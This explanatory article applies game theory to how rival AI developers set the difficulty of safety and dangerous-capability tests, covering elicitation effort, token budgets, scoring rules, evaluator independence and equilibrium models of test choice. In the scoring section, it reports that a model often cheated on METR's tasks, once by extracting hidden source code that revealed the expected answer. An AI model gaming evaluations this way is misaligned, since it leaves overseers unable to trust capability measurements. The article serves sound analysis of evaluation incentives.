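# How competing AI developers choose the stringency of their safety tests

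## What a developer decides when it sets a safety test

AI developers test their systems for dangerous abilities before release. A typical test, called an evaluation, measures whether a model can break into a company's network unaided or help a novice make a biological weapon. Every major laboratory now publishes such results (Kaur, 2026, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*), and regulators have begun to base decisions on them. The company that wants to release the model usually also writes the test. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to predict what sort of test such a company will write when a rival is writing one too.

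Two developers, A and B, have new models that are about equally capable and nearly ready. A bank will choose one of the models after reading their test results. Each developer must decide whether to write an easy test that its model will almost surely pass, or a hard one that would impress the bank far more if the model passed.

The threshold of the test, written θ, is the level of quality or safety that a system must reach to pass. The judge (economists usually write "principal" or "receiver") reads the results and awards a prize based on them, such as a contract or a licence. Here the judge is the bank, but elsewhere it may be a regulator or the public. A and B are in a contest because what A gains from passing depends on how B does. If the bank would buy from every developer with a passing model, A could ignore B.

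### An easy pass proves less

More systems pass a soft test, but passing a tough one raises the judge's opinion of a system more. *The Optimal Choice of Pre-launch Reviewer* (Gill and Sgroi, 2008) models this trade-off in product launches and gives an example of each choice involving a Microsoft product. Microsoft chose a soft reviewer for Windows Vista, giving the exclusive early preview to a blogger known for favouring the company. The studio Gearbox chose a tough one for the PC version of the game Halo, inviting Gamespy, one of the few review sites that had not given the original near-perfect marks.

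To quantify the trade-off, *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (Banerjee, Kempe and Kleinberg, 2021) scores each system's quality from 0 to 1 by its rank among all possible systems. A system at 0.8 is better than 80% of them, so a threshold of 0.8 fails 80% of systems and passes 20%. In general, a system's chance of passing a threshold θ is 1 − θ. If a judge knows only that a system passed, the best estimate of its quality is (1 + θ)/2, the midpoint between θ and 1. If the judge knows only that it failed, the best estimate is θ/2.

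| Threshold θ | Chance of passing | Judge's estimate after a pass | Judge's estimate after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.90 | 0.40 |

Failing an easy test badly damages a system's reputation, while failing a hard one leaves it only a little below average. In every row, the average of the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.5, because the choice of test doesn't change how good systems are on average. A developer whose reward rose in exact proportion to the judge's estimate would therefore have no reason to prefer one test to another. Developers have a reason to prefer one when the prize is all-or-nothing, like the bank's contract.

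The scale only ranks systems by safety. The safer of two systems may still be dangerous, and the difference in safety between 0.90 and 0.95 may be large or trivial.

### What "passing" means when the ability is dangerous

In a dangerous-capability test, the developer wants its model to stay below a stated level of ability, and "passing" means that the testers did not find ability at that level. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and reports that none of them reached High in AI self-improvement. In the terms used here, the models passed on self-improvement and failed on the other two. OpenAI released them with extra safeguards, so failing a test does not necessarily prevent a release. For these tests, quality on the 0 to 1 scale means safety, and a lower capability trigger makes a test harder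 to pass.

A model is more likely to pass a safety test if testers make little effort to draw out its abilities, a job the field calls elicitation. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warned in an early protocol that testers can easily get misleading results without deliberate elicitation, and that even after some effort they can't be sure what stronger abilities would appear under other conditions. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluation, goes further and treats a capability claim that omits the elicitation method as a claim about the tested configuration only.

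The effort a developer puts into a safety test can by itself change the result. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran models through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network and varied the budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes as it works. With 10 million tokens, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 steps on average. Across the institute's experiments, raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and a gain of that size would bring the average from 9.8 steps to more than 15. If a developer's written policy set the trigger at 12 steps, its model could pass with the smaller budget and fail with the larger one under the same policy.

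UK AISI saw no plateau in success rates as token budgets grew, so its data do not show a natural place to stop. Cost is one reason to limit the budget. UK AISI reports that each doubling adds about the same absolute amount to the success rate, so further gains on hard tasks get exponentially more expensive. A small budget can also have a legitimate purpose. UK AISI caps some of its own tests at 2.5 million tokens to keep models comparable, and acknowledges that the cap understates what they can do. An outsider who sees a modest budget cannot tell whether the developer was saving money or making the test easier to pass.

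### The parts of a strict test

Stringency, meaning how hard a test is to pass, has several parts, and the written trigger level is the easiest to see. Kaur points out that the harm rate testers observe depends not only on the model but also on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat they have in mind and how they sample. Changing any of these testing choices changes the rate, even if the model stays the same.

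Besides giving a model more tokens, testers can elicit its abilities by giving it software tools, letting it try repeatedly, or using a "helpful-only" variant that has not been trained to refuse. A model that solves a hacking problem on one attempt in ten has about a 72% chance of solving it at least once in twelve independent attempts. As one measure of sufficient effort, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies on whether the testers' elicitation matches what likely attackers could manage.

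Developers' reported testing practices varied widely in late 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers. OpenAI reported twelve attempts per problem in some cyber tests of GPT-5, and Google DeepMind reported between 10 and 50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic reported five attempts on a virology test and the use of helpful-only variants. The comparison found no mention of elicitation methods for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, which may be due to limited reporting, limited testing, or both.

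The number of prompts in a test matters because an unsafe model can pass by luck. If passing requires no harmful answers, a model that answers 1% of prompts harmfully will pass a test of 100 independent prompts 37% of the time. Kaur calculates that 299 prompts bring that chance below 5%. Detecting rarer harms takes far more prompts. A model that answers 0.1% of prompts harmfully will pass a test of 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, about 59% of the time.

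A developer also chooses how to score a test and how much margin for error to require. METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it accepted them as successes. METR regarded none of these figures as robust and relied on other evidence to judge the model's abilities. If a developer had set its trigger at 24 hours, for example, the model would pass only if cheating counted as failure. Even under that rule, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 40 hours, so the model would pass if the policy used the central estimate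 but fail if it required the whole interval to lie below 24.

All this work takes time, and a developer in a race has little of it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they usually cannot build new tests or rerun failed ones. Charnock and colleagues also concede that longer windows may delay releases. By mid-2026, some testers interviewed for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) were getting days instead of the weeks they once had.

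Finally, the developer decides who runs the test and on what terms. The European code requires its signatories to bring in independent evaluators. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists exceptions to this requirement for models already proven comparably safe and for developers that cannot find evaluators despite reasonable efforts. An outside evaluator is still not fully independent of the developer. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that have given it access and tokens. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it told readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight,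 since OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side."

### Choosing against a rival

A and B can each choose from a wide range of tests because a test has so many adjustable parts. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices from which no developer gains by changing only its own. Suppose, for simplicity, that both models would certainly pass either of two tests, and that the harder test costs $1 million more to run. The bank gives its $10 million contract to the developer that uses the harder test, and tosses a coin if both use the same one.

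If both developers use the easy test, each expects $5 million. This is not an equilibrium, because A could switch to the hard test and clear $9 million. If both use the hard test, each expects only $4 million, but neither switches back because a developer that did so alone would get nothing. Two hard tests are therefore an equilibrium, even though both developers would earn more with two easy ones. If the bank instead sees only that each model passed, the hard test costs $1 million and wins nothing extra, so the equilibrium is two easy tests.

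Some contests have no equilibrium in fixed choices. Say a regulator has time to rerun only one of A's two sets of tests, cyber or biology, and A has the staff to do only one of them properly. If A always skimps on biology, the regulator will learn to check biology, and A will then skimp on cyber instead. The equilibrium is a mixed strategy, in which each side chooses at random among its options with set probabilities. If both sides toss a fair coin, the regulator catches the skimped tests half the time, and neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Companies presumably don't set safety policy at random, so a mixed strategy is perhaps better read as a description of how unpredictable a developer's choice must look to its rival.

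A developer commits to a test by fixing and announcing it before knowing the result, with no way to change the test or hide the result afterwards. A developer can gain a lot by not committing. For example, if an unsafe model passes a noisy test by luck one time in five, a developer that runs the test five times and publishes only the best result will have a pass to show about two times in three.

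Banerjee and colleagues assume that developers commit fully and do not yet know how good their products are, though they describe reality as lying somewhere between full commitment and none. Gill and Sgroi instead assume that the seller knows whether its product is good. In their model, a bad seller copies whatever test a good one would choose, so the choice of test reveals nothing about the product and the judge learns only from the result. An AI developer is somewhere between knowing nothing and knowing for certain, because it has watched its model throughout training and probably knows a fair amount before it settles on a final test.

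### What tips the choice

Whether A and B drift toward easy or hard tests depends partly on how many developers can win. A faces a different problem when a bank will sign with every developer that convinces it than when the bank will sign only one contract. It also matters how much of a test's difficulty the judge can see, because developers publish the written trigger level far more often than the token budget used in testing.

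Delay also matters, because if a thorough test takes a month and B releases in the meantime, A falls behind even when its model passes. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people playing a simplified technology race chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. The incentive to test less thoroughly is stronger if the harm from a bad release falls mostly on people other than the developer, which economists call an externality.

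A developer also decides who supplies its test. A and B have so far written their own, but either could hire an outside evaluator. An evaluator that depends on developers for business or access has its own stake in how often they pass.

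## One prize or many: when an easy test is enough to win

A developer with no rival has the simplest choice of test. Suppose it applies to a regulator that will approve any system whose expected quality is high enough. Tests cost nothing, the developer commits to one before it knows how good its system is, and the regulator sees both the test's passing threshold and the result.

### One developer and a fixed bar

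On the 0 to 1 scale, an untested system has an expected quality of 0.5. Write r for the lowest expected quality that the judge will accept. If r is 0.5 or less, the judge would approve the system untested, so the developer gains nothing from a test and usually puts a certain approval at risk by taking one. (The exceptions are tests so hard that even a failure leaves the estimate above the bar.)

If r is above 0.5, the developer needs a pass. The judge approves after a pass if the resulting estimate, (1 + θ)/2, is at least r, which means θ ≥ 2r − 1. A harder test would lower the chance of passing with no added benefit, because approval is all-or-nothing. The developer therefore chooses θ = 2r − 1 and passes with probability 2(1 − r).

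If the judge requires an average quality of 0.7, the developer sets its threshold at 0.4 and passes 60% of the time. Systems that pass have qualities spread evenly between 0.4 and 1, so their average is 0.7 and half of them fall below it. Suppose the judge values each approval at the system's quality minus 0.7. The judge's losses on the worse half then cancel its gains on the better half, leaving it no better off than if it had rejected every system.

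| Judge's bar r | Developer's threshold | Passes the developer's test | Would pass a threshold set at r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 80% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 60% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 20% | 10% |

The last column shows what would happen if the judge wrote the test. The judge would want to pass only the systems that are individually worth approving. The developer's test always passes twice as many.

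A judge with a true bar of 0.7 could get its ideal test by insisting on 0.85, because the developer would then need a threshold of 0.7. But this works only if the judge can credibly commit to the higher bar. Otherwise the developer can set an easier threshold of 0.4, and the judge has no reason to refuse a system that passes, because its expected quality is 0.7.

### When a system is either safe or unsafe

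The same thing happens when quality has only two levels. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but must by law report everything the investigation finds. The court initially puts the probability of guilt at 30% and convicts if it reaches 50%.

A developer could be in the same position as the prosecutor. Of every 100 systems, 30 are safe, and the regulator approves any system it thinks is at least 50% likely to be safe. It approves none without a test and 30 with a perfect test. The developer does best with a test that passes all 30 safe systems and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. A system that passes is then 50% likely to be safe, which is just enough for approval, so the regulator approves all 60, including the 30 unsafe ones.

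The regulator knows how the developer designed the test and why, but it gains nothing by ignoring the result. It makes the right decision 70 times in 100 whether it rejects every system or follows the test. When it follows the test, it correctly approves 30 safe systems and correctly rejects 40 unsafe ones.

The only errors in this test are false passes. The developer has no reason to let a safe system fail, so a failure proves that the system is unsafe. A dangerous-capability test with light elicitation could have roughly the same pattern of errors, since it sometimes passes a model that has the ability but never fails one that lacks it.

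Kamenica and Gentzkow's result requires commitment and a judge who initially isn't confident enough to approve. A regulator that starts out 60% confident that a system is safe, and needs only 50%, will approve it without any test.

### Choosing a friendly certifier

A developer that doesn't write its own test may still choose who does. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, study sponsors of an idea, such as authors, issuers of securities and backers of technical standards. Each sponsor chooses among certifiers that differ in how much weight they give sponsors' interests relative to users'.

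The sponsor chooses the friendliest certifier whose endorsement still persuades users. Banerjee and colleagues point out that, in its basic form, this is the same problem as a single firm choosing a threshold. If users require an average of 0.7, the sponsor wants a certifier that endorses everything above 0.4. Users would ignore a friendlier one. *Certifying New Technologies* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) likewise shows that, when no news arrives later, a certifier is effective only if it puts enough weight on users' interests.

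Sponsors of better technology can use friendlier certifiers. Users who need an average of 0.6 will trust a certifier with a threshold of 0.2. Users who need 0.9 will trust one only if its threshold is at least 0.8.

A sponsor can also win users over with concessions, such as cheaper licences. In an example where each adoption earns the sponsor 0.3, on the same scale as quality, a price cut gives users 0.1 of that. For a technology with a bar of 0.7, the cut lowers the bar to 0.6 and raises the chance of endorsement from 60% to 80%, but the sponsor's expected profit falls from 0.18 to 0.16. For a weaker technology with a bar of 0.9, the same cut raises the chance of endorsement from 20% to 40%, and expected profit rises from 0.06 to 0.08. This agrees with Lerner and Tirole's finding that sponsors of more attractive standards make fewer concessions. An AI developer's equivalent might be to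 offer extra safeguards or restricted access to a judge that the test result alone would not convince.

Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, tested these predictions on data from nearly 60 standards bodies. As predicted, bodies that were friendlier to sponsors asked them for fewer concessions. This link was stronger in sub-fields with many bodies to choose from, which fits a theory in which sponsors shop around. Sponsors also tended to use friendlier bodies in mature fields, where Chiao and colleagues expected the technology to be more attractive.

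These are correlations, and a field's maturity is only a rough proxy for the quality of a standard. The concessions involved patents and licensing rather than safety. The study is still useful evidence that sponsors choose a certifier based on what it takes to convince their users.

### When stronger evidence earns a higher price

So far, a pass has either persuaded the judge or failed to, and any evidence beyond what was needed to persuade made no difference. In Gill and Sgroi's model, the seller sets its price after the test result, so stronger evidence earns it more money. The seller knows the product's quality, and each buyer has some private information about it.

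Gill and Sgroi hold fixed the test's expertise, which is the gap between a good product's chance of passing and a bad one's. If the gap is 50 percentage points, the softest test passes every good product and half the bad ones, while the toughest passes half the good products and no bad ones. A test in between might pass 75% of good products and 25% of bad ones.

The next table applies their formulas to the simplest case, in which buyers have no private information and will pay a price equal to the probability they assign to the product being good, so a product known to be good sells for 1. Each entry is the amount a seller with a good product can expect to earn.

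| Buyers' initial belief | No test | Softest test | Middling test | Toughest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.300 | 0.462 | 0.453 | 0.588 |
| 70% | 0.700 | 0.824 | 0.766 | 0.769 |

When buyers are sceptical, a seller with a good product earns most from the toughest test. The product passes half the time, and a pass proves it is good, so the seller can charge 1. If it fails, buyers' belief that it is good falls only from 30% to about 18%, because they know that good products often fail this test. A good product always passes the softest test, but passing raises belief only to 46%. When buyers start at 70%, belief has less room to rise, and the seller earns more from the certain pass on the softest test.

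The middling test earns the least of the three in both rows. Gill and Sgroi prove that a seller in their model always prefers either the easiest or the toughest test. As a test gets tougher, the chance of passing falls at a steady rate, while the effect of a pass on buyers' beliefs grows at an increasing rate. A seller that can adjust its price benefits from that accelerating growth. Any test is also better than none, because a seller that knows its product is good also knows it is more likely to pass than buyers think.

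The toughest test is best when buyers start below 50% and have very little private information. The softest test is best when buyers start above 50% with little private information. It is also best when their private information is very good, because a good seller then expects most buyers to think well of its product already and has little to gain by risking a failure.

Gill and Sgroi attribute their disagreement with Lerner and Tirole to pricing. Lerner and Tirole's certifier takes any later price rise into account before it endorses, so the sponsor can't use a tough endorsement to charge more. When Gill and Sgroi studied fixed prices, the best test was only mildly tough.

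Gill and Sgroi's cases illustrate their theory but don't test it. In one case, Sarah Palin, who was a little-known governor when she became the Republican candidate for vice-president in 2008, gave an exclusive interview to Katie Couric of CBS, a network they place to Palin's left. The interview went badly, but they argue that the risk may have been sensible because centrist voters knew little about her.

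By this logic, an obscure AI developer whose customers doubt its models should choose the hardest test it can find, and an established one whose models customers already know should choose the easiest. This holds only if the developer can charge more after a more convincing pass. Permission to release a model, by contrast, is worth the same whether the regulator was barely persuaded or completely certain.

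### Two developers and one slot

A rival can give an applicant reason to produce stronger evidence, even when the value of the prize is fixed. *Limited Capacity in Project Selection* (Boleslavsky and Cotton, 2015) adds a second applicant to the two-state problem. Each applicant has a proposal that is either good or bad, and designs a test of it in advance. The judge sees both designs and both results, and may have room to accept both proposals or only one.

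As before, A's and B's systems each have a 30% chance of being safe, and the judge must believe a system is at least 50% likely to be safe to accept it. If the judge can accept both, neither developer's result affects the other's, so each uses the test that passes 60% of systems. Half of the systems that pass are unsafe.

If the judge can accept only one, those tests no longer form an equilibrium. A passes 60% of the time. When it does, it wins if B fails and half the time if B passes, so its chance of winning is 42%. If A makes its test slightly harder, so that a pass means a 51% chance of safety instead of 50%, it passes a little less often, about 59% of the time, but a pass now always beats B's. A's chance of winning rises from 42% to 59%.

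B can respond with a test whose pass means a 52% chance of safety, A with one at 53%, and so on. This escalation stops being worthwhile at 80%. Because just 30% of systems are safe, a developer using a test at that level can pass only 37.5% of the time. If B is at 80%, A can go slightly higher and win 37.5% of the time. A can also drop back to the easiest sufficient test, which it passes 60% of the time, and win whenever it passes and B fails, which is also 37.5% of the time. If B is above 80%, A does better by dropping back. The escalation would then start again, so no single level of difficulty is stable.

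Boleslavsky and Cotton show that, in equilibrium, each developer uses a test with many possible grades. In this example, each test has a 57% chance of showing that the system is certainly unsafe. Otherwise, the probability that the system is safe, given its grade, is equally likely to be anywhere between 50% and 88%. A developer could get the same effect by choosing at random among pass-fail tests of different difficulty, but one graded test is enough because its result is already uncertain.

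In this equilibrium, a developer's chance of winning is proportional to the belief it produces, rising from 57% at a belief of 50% to 100% at a belief of 88%. Beliefs must average 30% whatever the test, so a developer that aims for higher beliefs produces them less often. The two effects cancel exactly, so neither developer gains by making its test harder or easier. Boleslavsky and Cotton compare the contest to an auction in which every bidder pays its bid, win or lose. Here, the greater risk of a bad result that comes with aiming for a high belief takes the place of the payment.

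| | Room for both | Room for one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given developer wins approval | 60% | 34% |
| Safe systems approved, on average | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Unsafe systems approved, on average | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Chance that an approved system is safe | 50% | 71% |

With one slot, the judge gives up a few safe systems and avoids two-thirds of the unsafe ones. The lone regulator could not achieve this by announcing a higher bar. A judge with only one slot can credibly reject an acceptable system because it has a better one to take instead.

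### When the judge is better off with one slot

In Boleslavsky and Cotton's model, with a 50% bar, the judge gains 0.5 by approving a safe system and loses 0.5 by approving an unsafe one. In the example above, the judge's expected gain is zero when both systems can be approved and 0.14 when only one can. This comparison changes as the judge's confidence in the systems before testing increases.

| Chance that each system is safe | Judge's gain with room for both | Judge's gain with room for one |
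|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.33 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.50 |

When each system has a 70% or 90% chance of being safe, a judge with room for both approves both and learns nothing useful. If there is room for only one, competition makes both developers use tests that fully reveal whether their systems are safe, as it does in this example whenever the chance of safety is at least two-thirds. Full information is worth more to the judge than a second slot at 70%, but less at 90%, because both systems are usually safe and a judge with one slot has to turn one away. The two arrangements are equally good at about 73%.

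The general result also covers unevenly matched applicants. If the judge would reject at least one of the proposals on its initial belief, it does better with one slot. Otherwise, it may prefer two. Boleslavsky and Cotton suggest that a philanthropist might therefore give a foundation less money than it could usefully spend, so that applicants have to produce better evidence. The shortage has to be real, because if applicants expect the philanthropist to find more money for a second strong proposal, each of them again needs only to meet the minimum standard for funding.

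A developer with a better reputation can choose a test that reveals less. If A's chance of being safe rises from 30% to 40% while B's stays at 30%, B keeps the same test, but A switches to one that its system fails 37% of the time instead of 57%. The other 20 points go to results that leave the judge thinking A's system is exactly 50% likely to be safe. With such a result, A wins only if B's system fails its test. A therefore uses its better reputation to avoid some failures, and results above 50% become no more likely.

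A stronger rival has the opposite effect. Boleslavsky and Cotton prove that a developer's evidence never becomes less informative as its opponent's prospects improve, and becomes more informative when the gap is large enough. Banerjee and colleagues report that Au and Kawai extended the model to larger fields and found that applicants approach full disclosure as their number grows.

These theorems assume that developers can't hide their test results and that the judge understands every test. Boleslavsky and Cotton also let applicants design any test they like, including one with many grades. If developers can only set a pass-fail threshold, the game is somewhat different, and the judge can learn less from a very hard test than from a moderate one.

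### Which AI prizes are scarce

An exclusive contract is the clearest case of a single slot. If a bank will run its fraud detection on only one model and wants the safest, A gains nothing from a pass when B has a better one. The same would be true of a place as the only built-in assistant on a phone, if the phone maker chose on safety. The judge's limits can also restrict the number of slots. Boleslavsky and Cotton mention limited time and bureaucratic hurdles as well as limited budgets, so an agency with enough staff to approve only one model this quarter would have one slot even if its rules set no quota.

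Permission to release is closer to the case where every developer can win. A regulator that licenses every model meeting a standard can license both A's and B's. The two developers still compete, since A may well earn more if B is refused. But A's test has no effect on whether B passes, so A does best by maximising its own chance of approval, which means picking the easiest test that will persuade the regulator. If nobody can refuse a release, or the regulator would approve an untested model, this argument gives A no reason to test.

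Many commercial prizes probably fall between the two. If a customer buys from two of five suppliers, the slots are scarce, but a developer can win one without having the best evidence. If a customer lets its staff use any approved model, approvals are not scarce, even if one model later gets most of the use.

For a single prize to make tests stricter, safety evidence must also decide who wins it. In Boleslavsky and Cotton's model, the judge cares only about quality, so the slot goes to the proposal with the strongest evidence of it. A bank also cares about price and capability. Suppose it considers only systems it believes are at least 50% likely to be safe, then buys the most capable of them. Only one developer will get the contract, but neither can improve its chances by showing that its system is safer than the bank requires. Each will therefore use the test that passes 60% of systems,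 as it would if the bank could buy from both.

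## Two developers, one winner and tests whose difficulty is known

Now suppose the bank judges the two systems on safety alone and has to sign with either A or B. Banerjee and colleagues analyse this contest for pass-fail tests. Quality is again a rank from 0 to 1, and the two systems' qualities are independent. Each developer commits to a threshold without knowing how good its system is. The bank sees both thresholds and both results and tries to pick the better system. Each developer wants only the contract, tests are free, and failing a test hurts a developer only by lowering its chance of winning.

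The bank only needs to be able to check that each developer followed the procedure it announced, not to run the tests itself. For example, its auditors might be able to read the logs of a cyber evaluation that the bank could never have built.

### How the judge picks a winner

A pass never leaves the judge's estimate of a system's quality below 0.5, and a fail never leaves it above 0.5, no matter how easy or hard the test is. So a pass beats a fail even when the pass came on a far easier test. If A passes a test that 95% of systems pass and B fails a test that 95% of systems fail, the bank's estimate is 0.525 for A and 0.475 for B, so A gets the contract.

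If both developers pass or both fail, the one with the harder test wins, because passing a harder test is better evidence and failing it is less damning. If their thresholds and results are the same, the bank tosses a coin.

These rules determine each developer's chance of winning, given A's threshold θ and B's threshold θ′. If A's test is harder, A loses only when it fails and B passes, with probability θ(1 − θ′), so A's chance of winning is 1 − θ(1 − θ′). If A's test is easier, A wins only when it passes and B fails, so its chance is (1 − θ)θ′.

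Say B has announced a threshold of 0.5.

| A's threshold | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 (every system passes) | 50% |
| 0.25 | 37.5% |
| 0.49 | 25.5% |
| 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.51 | 74.5% |
| 0.75 | 62.5% |
| 1 (no system passes) | 50% |

A nearly triples its chance of winning by moving its threshold from just below B's to just above it. A passes about half the time in both cases, but with the harder test, A instead of B wins whenever the two results match. Once A's threshold is above B's, raising it further only makes A fail more often.

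### Why no single threshold is stable

A developer that knows its rival's threshold θ′ can set its own slightly higher and win with probability 1 − θ′(1 − θ′), which is at least 75%. With any fixed pair of thresholds, at least one developer wins no more than half the time, so it would gain by moving to just above its rival's threshold.

A rival can exceed any threshold except 1, which no system passes. But if B chose 1, A could switch to a nearly trivial test and almost always pass and win. So no pair of fixed thresholds is an equilibrium.

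In Boleslavsky and Cotton's contest, setting a slightly harder test than the rival's eventually stopped being worthwhile. Here, it gives a better chance of winning than dropping to the easiest test as long as the rival's threshold θ′ is below 1. The advantage is (1 − θ′)², which soon becomes tiny as θ′ rises. When B's threshold is 0.5, going slightly higher wins 75% of the time and the easiest test wins 50%. When B's threshold is 0.9, the figures are 91% and 90%.

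### Deriving the equilibrium

The equilibrium has to be a mixed strategy. We write f(θ) for the density of B's choices, so B picks a threshold in a narrow band of width d around θ with probability f(θ) × d. We need to find the f that leaves A with nothing to gain from any particular threshold. Banerjee and colleagues use cumulative probabilities, but using the density is a little shorter and gives the same answer.

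In equilibrium, each developer must win exactly half the time. A could win half the contests by copying B's mixture, so A must win at least half. The same is true of B, and their chances of winning add up to one. Every threshold that A uses must also win half the time, since otherwise A would drop the ones that do worse.

The mixture can't have spikes or gaps. If B often chose exactly 0.6, A would never choose 0.6 or anything just below it, because a threshold slightly above 0.6 would do much better. If B never chose anything between 0.4 and 0.6, A would have no reason to use 0.6 rather than 0.4, because A would fail more often without improving its chance of having the stricter test. Banerjee and colleagues use these arguments to prove that both developers spread their choices over the whole range from 0 to 1.

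Now let A raise its threshold from θ by a tiny amount d. This has a benefit and a cost.

A benefits because its test becomes harder than some tests that used to be harder than A's. B chooses one of these tests with probability f(θ) × d. Having the harder test matters only if the two results match, which happens with probability D = θ² + (1 − θ)² when both tests are at about θ. The benefit is therefore f(θ) × D × d.

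The disadvantage is that A's system now fails if its quality lies in the narrow band between the old threshold and the new one, which happens with probability d. Failing rather than passing changes the winner if B passed an easier test or failed a harder one. If R is the combined probability of these two cases, the added risk of failure reduces A's chance of winning by R × d.

A is indifferent only if the benefit equals the cost, so

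f(θ) × D = R.

Both D and R change with θ. As θ rises past one of B's possible thresholds, that threshold moves from the "harder" group, where it counted towards R with B's chance of failing, θ, to the "easier" group, where it counts with B's chance of passing, 1 − θ. So R changes at the rate (1 − 2θ)f(θ). The rate of change of D is −2(1 − 2θ). Differentiating both sides of the equation gives

f′(θ) × D − 2(1 − 2θ)f(θ) = (1 − 2θ)f(θ),

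and therefore

f′(θ)/f(θ) = 3(1 − 2θ)/D.

The right-hand side is −3/2 times the proportional rate of change of D. A function whose proportional rate of change is always −3/2 times that of D must be a constant multiple of D^(−3/2).

The easiest test supplies the constant. A developer with θ = 0 always passes and wins only when its rival fails. Since this threshold must also win half the time, B must fail half the time. At θ = 0 every test B might use is harder than A's, so R is simply B's chance of failing, 1/2. D is 1 there, so f(0) = 1/2. The equilibrium density is

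f(θ) = 1 / (2(θ² + (1 − θ)²)^(3/2)).

Banerjee and colleagues prove that this is the only equilibrium and that both developers use the same mixture.

### How hard the chosen tests are

On average, a developer's system fails its own test half the time. The density of the chosen threshold is symmetric about 0.5, so a developer is as likely to choose a threshold below 0.2 as one above 0.8. The density peaks at about 1.41 at the median and falls to 0.5 at both ends.

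| Range of thresholds | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 13.6% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 22.5% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 27.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 22.5% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 13.6% |

By quarters, about 18% of choices fall in the easiest quarter of the range and another 18% in the hardest.

Competition thus makes tests moderately tough on average, which is still much tougher than a lone developer would choose for a judge who is easy to satisfy. A lone developer would choose a test of difficulty 0.5 only if the judge insisted on an average quality of 0.75. The bank in this contest sets no minimum quality, so the developers take tests only because they are competing with each other.

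A test that every system passes and a test that no system passes both do as well as any other. The bank learns nothing from either, because the result is certain in advance. Its estimate therefore stays at 0.5, and a developer using either test wins when its rival fails. In this model, setting an impossible safety test is equivalent to not testing, although it may look ambitious.

### How often the judge picks the worse system

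The judge's selection error is the probability that it picks the worse of the two systems. With no tests, it has to guess, so its error is 50%. Banerjee and colleagues compare the developers' own choices with three ways the judge could set the tests.

| Who sets the tests, and how | Selection error | Mistakes per 1,000 contests |
|---|---|---|
| Judge gives both developers the median test | 1/4 | 250 |
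| Developers choose | 0.23056 | 231 |
| Judge draws each threshold independently from between 1/4 and 3/4 | 5/24 | 208 |
| Judge assigns 1/3 to one developer and 2/3 to the other | 1/6 | 167 |

If both developers take the same test, the judge learns which system is better only when one passes and the other fails. When the results match, the judge tosses a coin, so its error rate is half the probability of a match, or (θ² + (1 − θ)²)/2. The error rate is lowest at θ = 0.5 and rises to 34% at θ = 0.8, because both systems will usually fail.

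Two different thresholds do better because they split the scale into three parts instead of two. Suppose A's threshold is 1/3 and B's is 2/3. If A's quality is 0.2 and B's is 0.5, both fail, and the judge correctly picks B because B's test was harder. If the qualities are swapped, A passes and B fails, and the judge correctly picks A. The judge makes mistakes only when both systems fall in the same third of the scale. That happens a third of the time, and the judge is then wrong half the time, so the error is 1/6.

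This assignment is slightly unfair, because the developer with the harder test wins 5/9 of the time. Assigning the tests by coin toss would give both developers the same chance beforehand, but one would still end up with the worse test. Drawing both thresholds from the same range treats the developers alike, but the error is higher because the two thresholds are sometimes close together.

Developers wouldn't keep to the assigned pair if they could choose. The developer at 1/3 wins 4/9 of the time but could raise its chance to nearly 7/9 by moving to just above 2/3.

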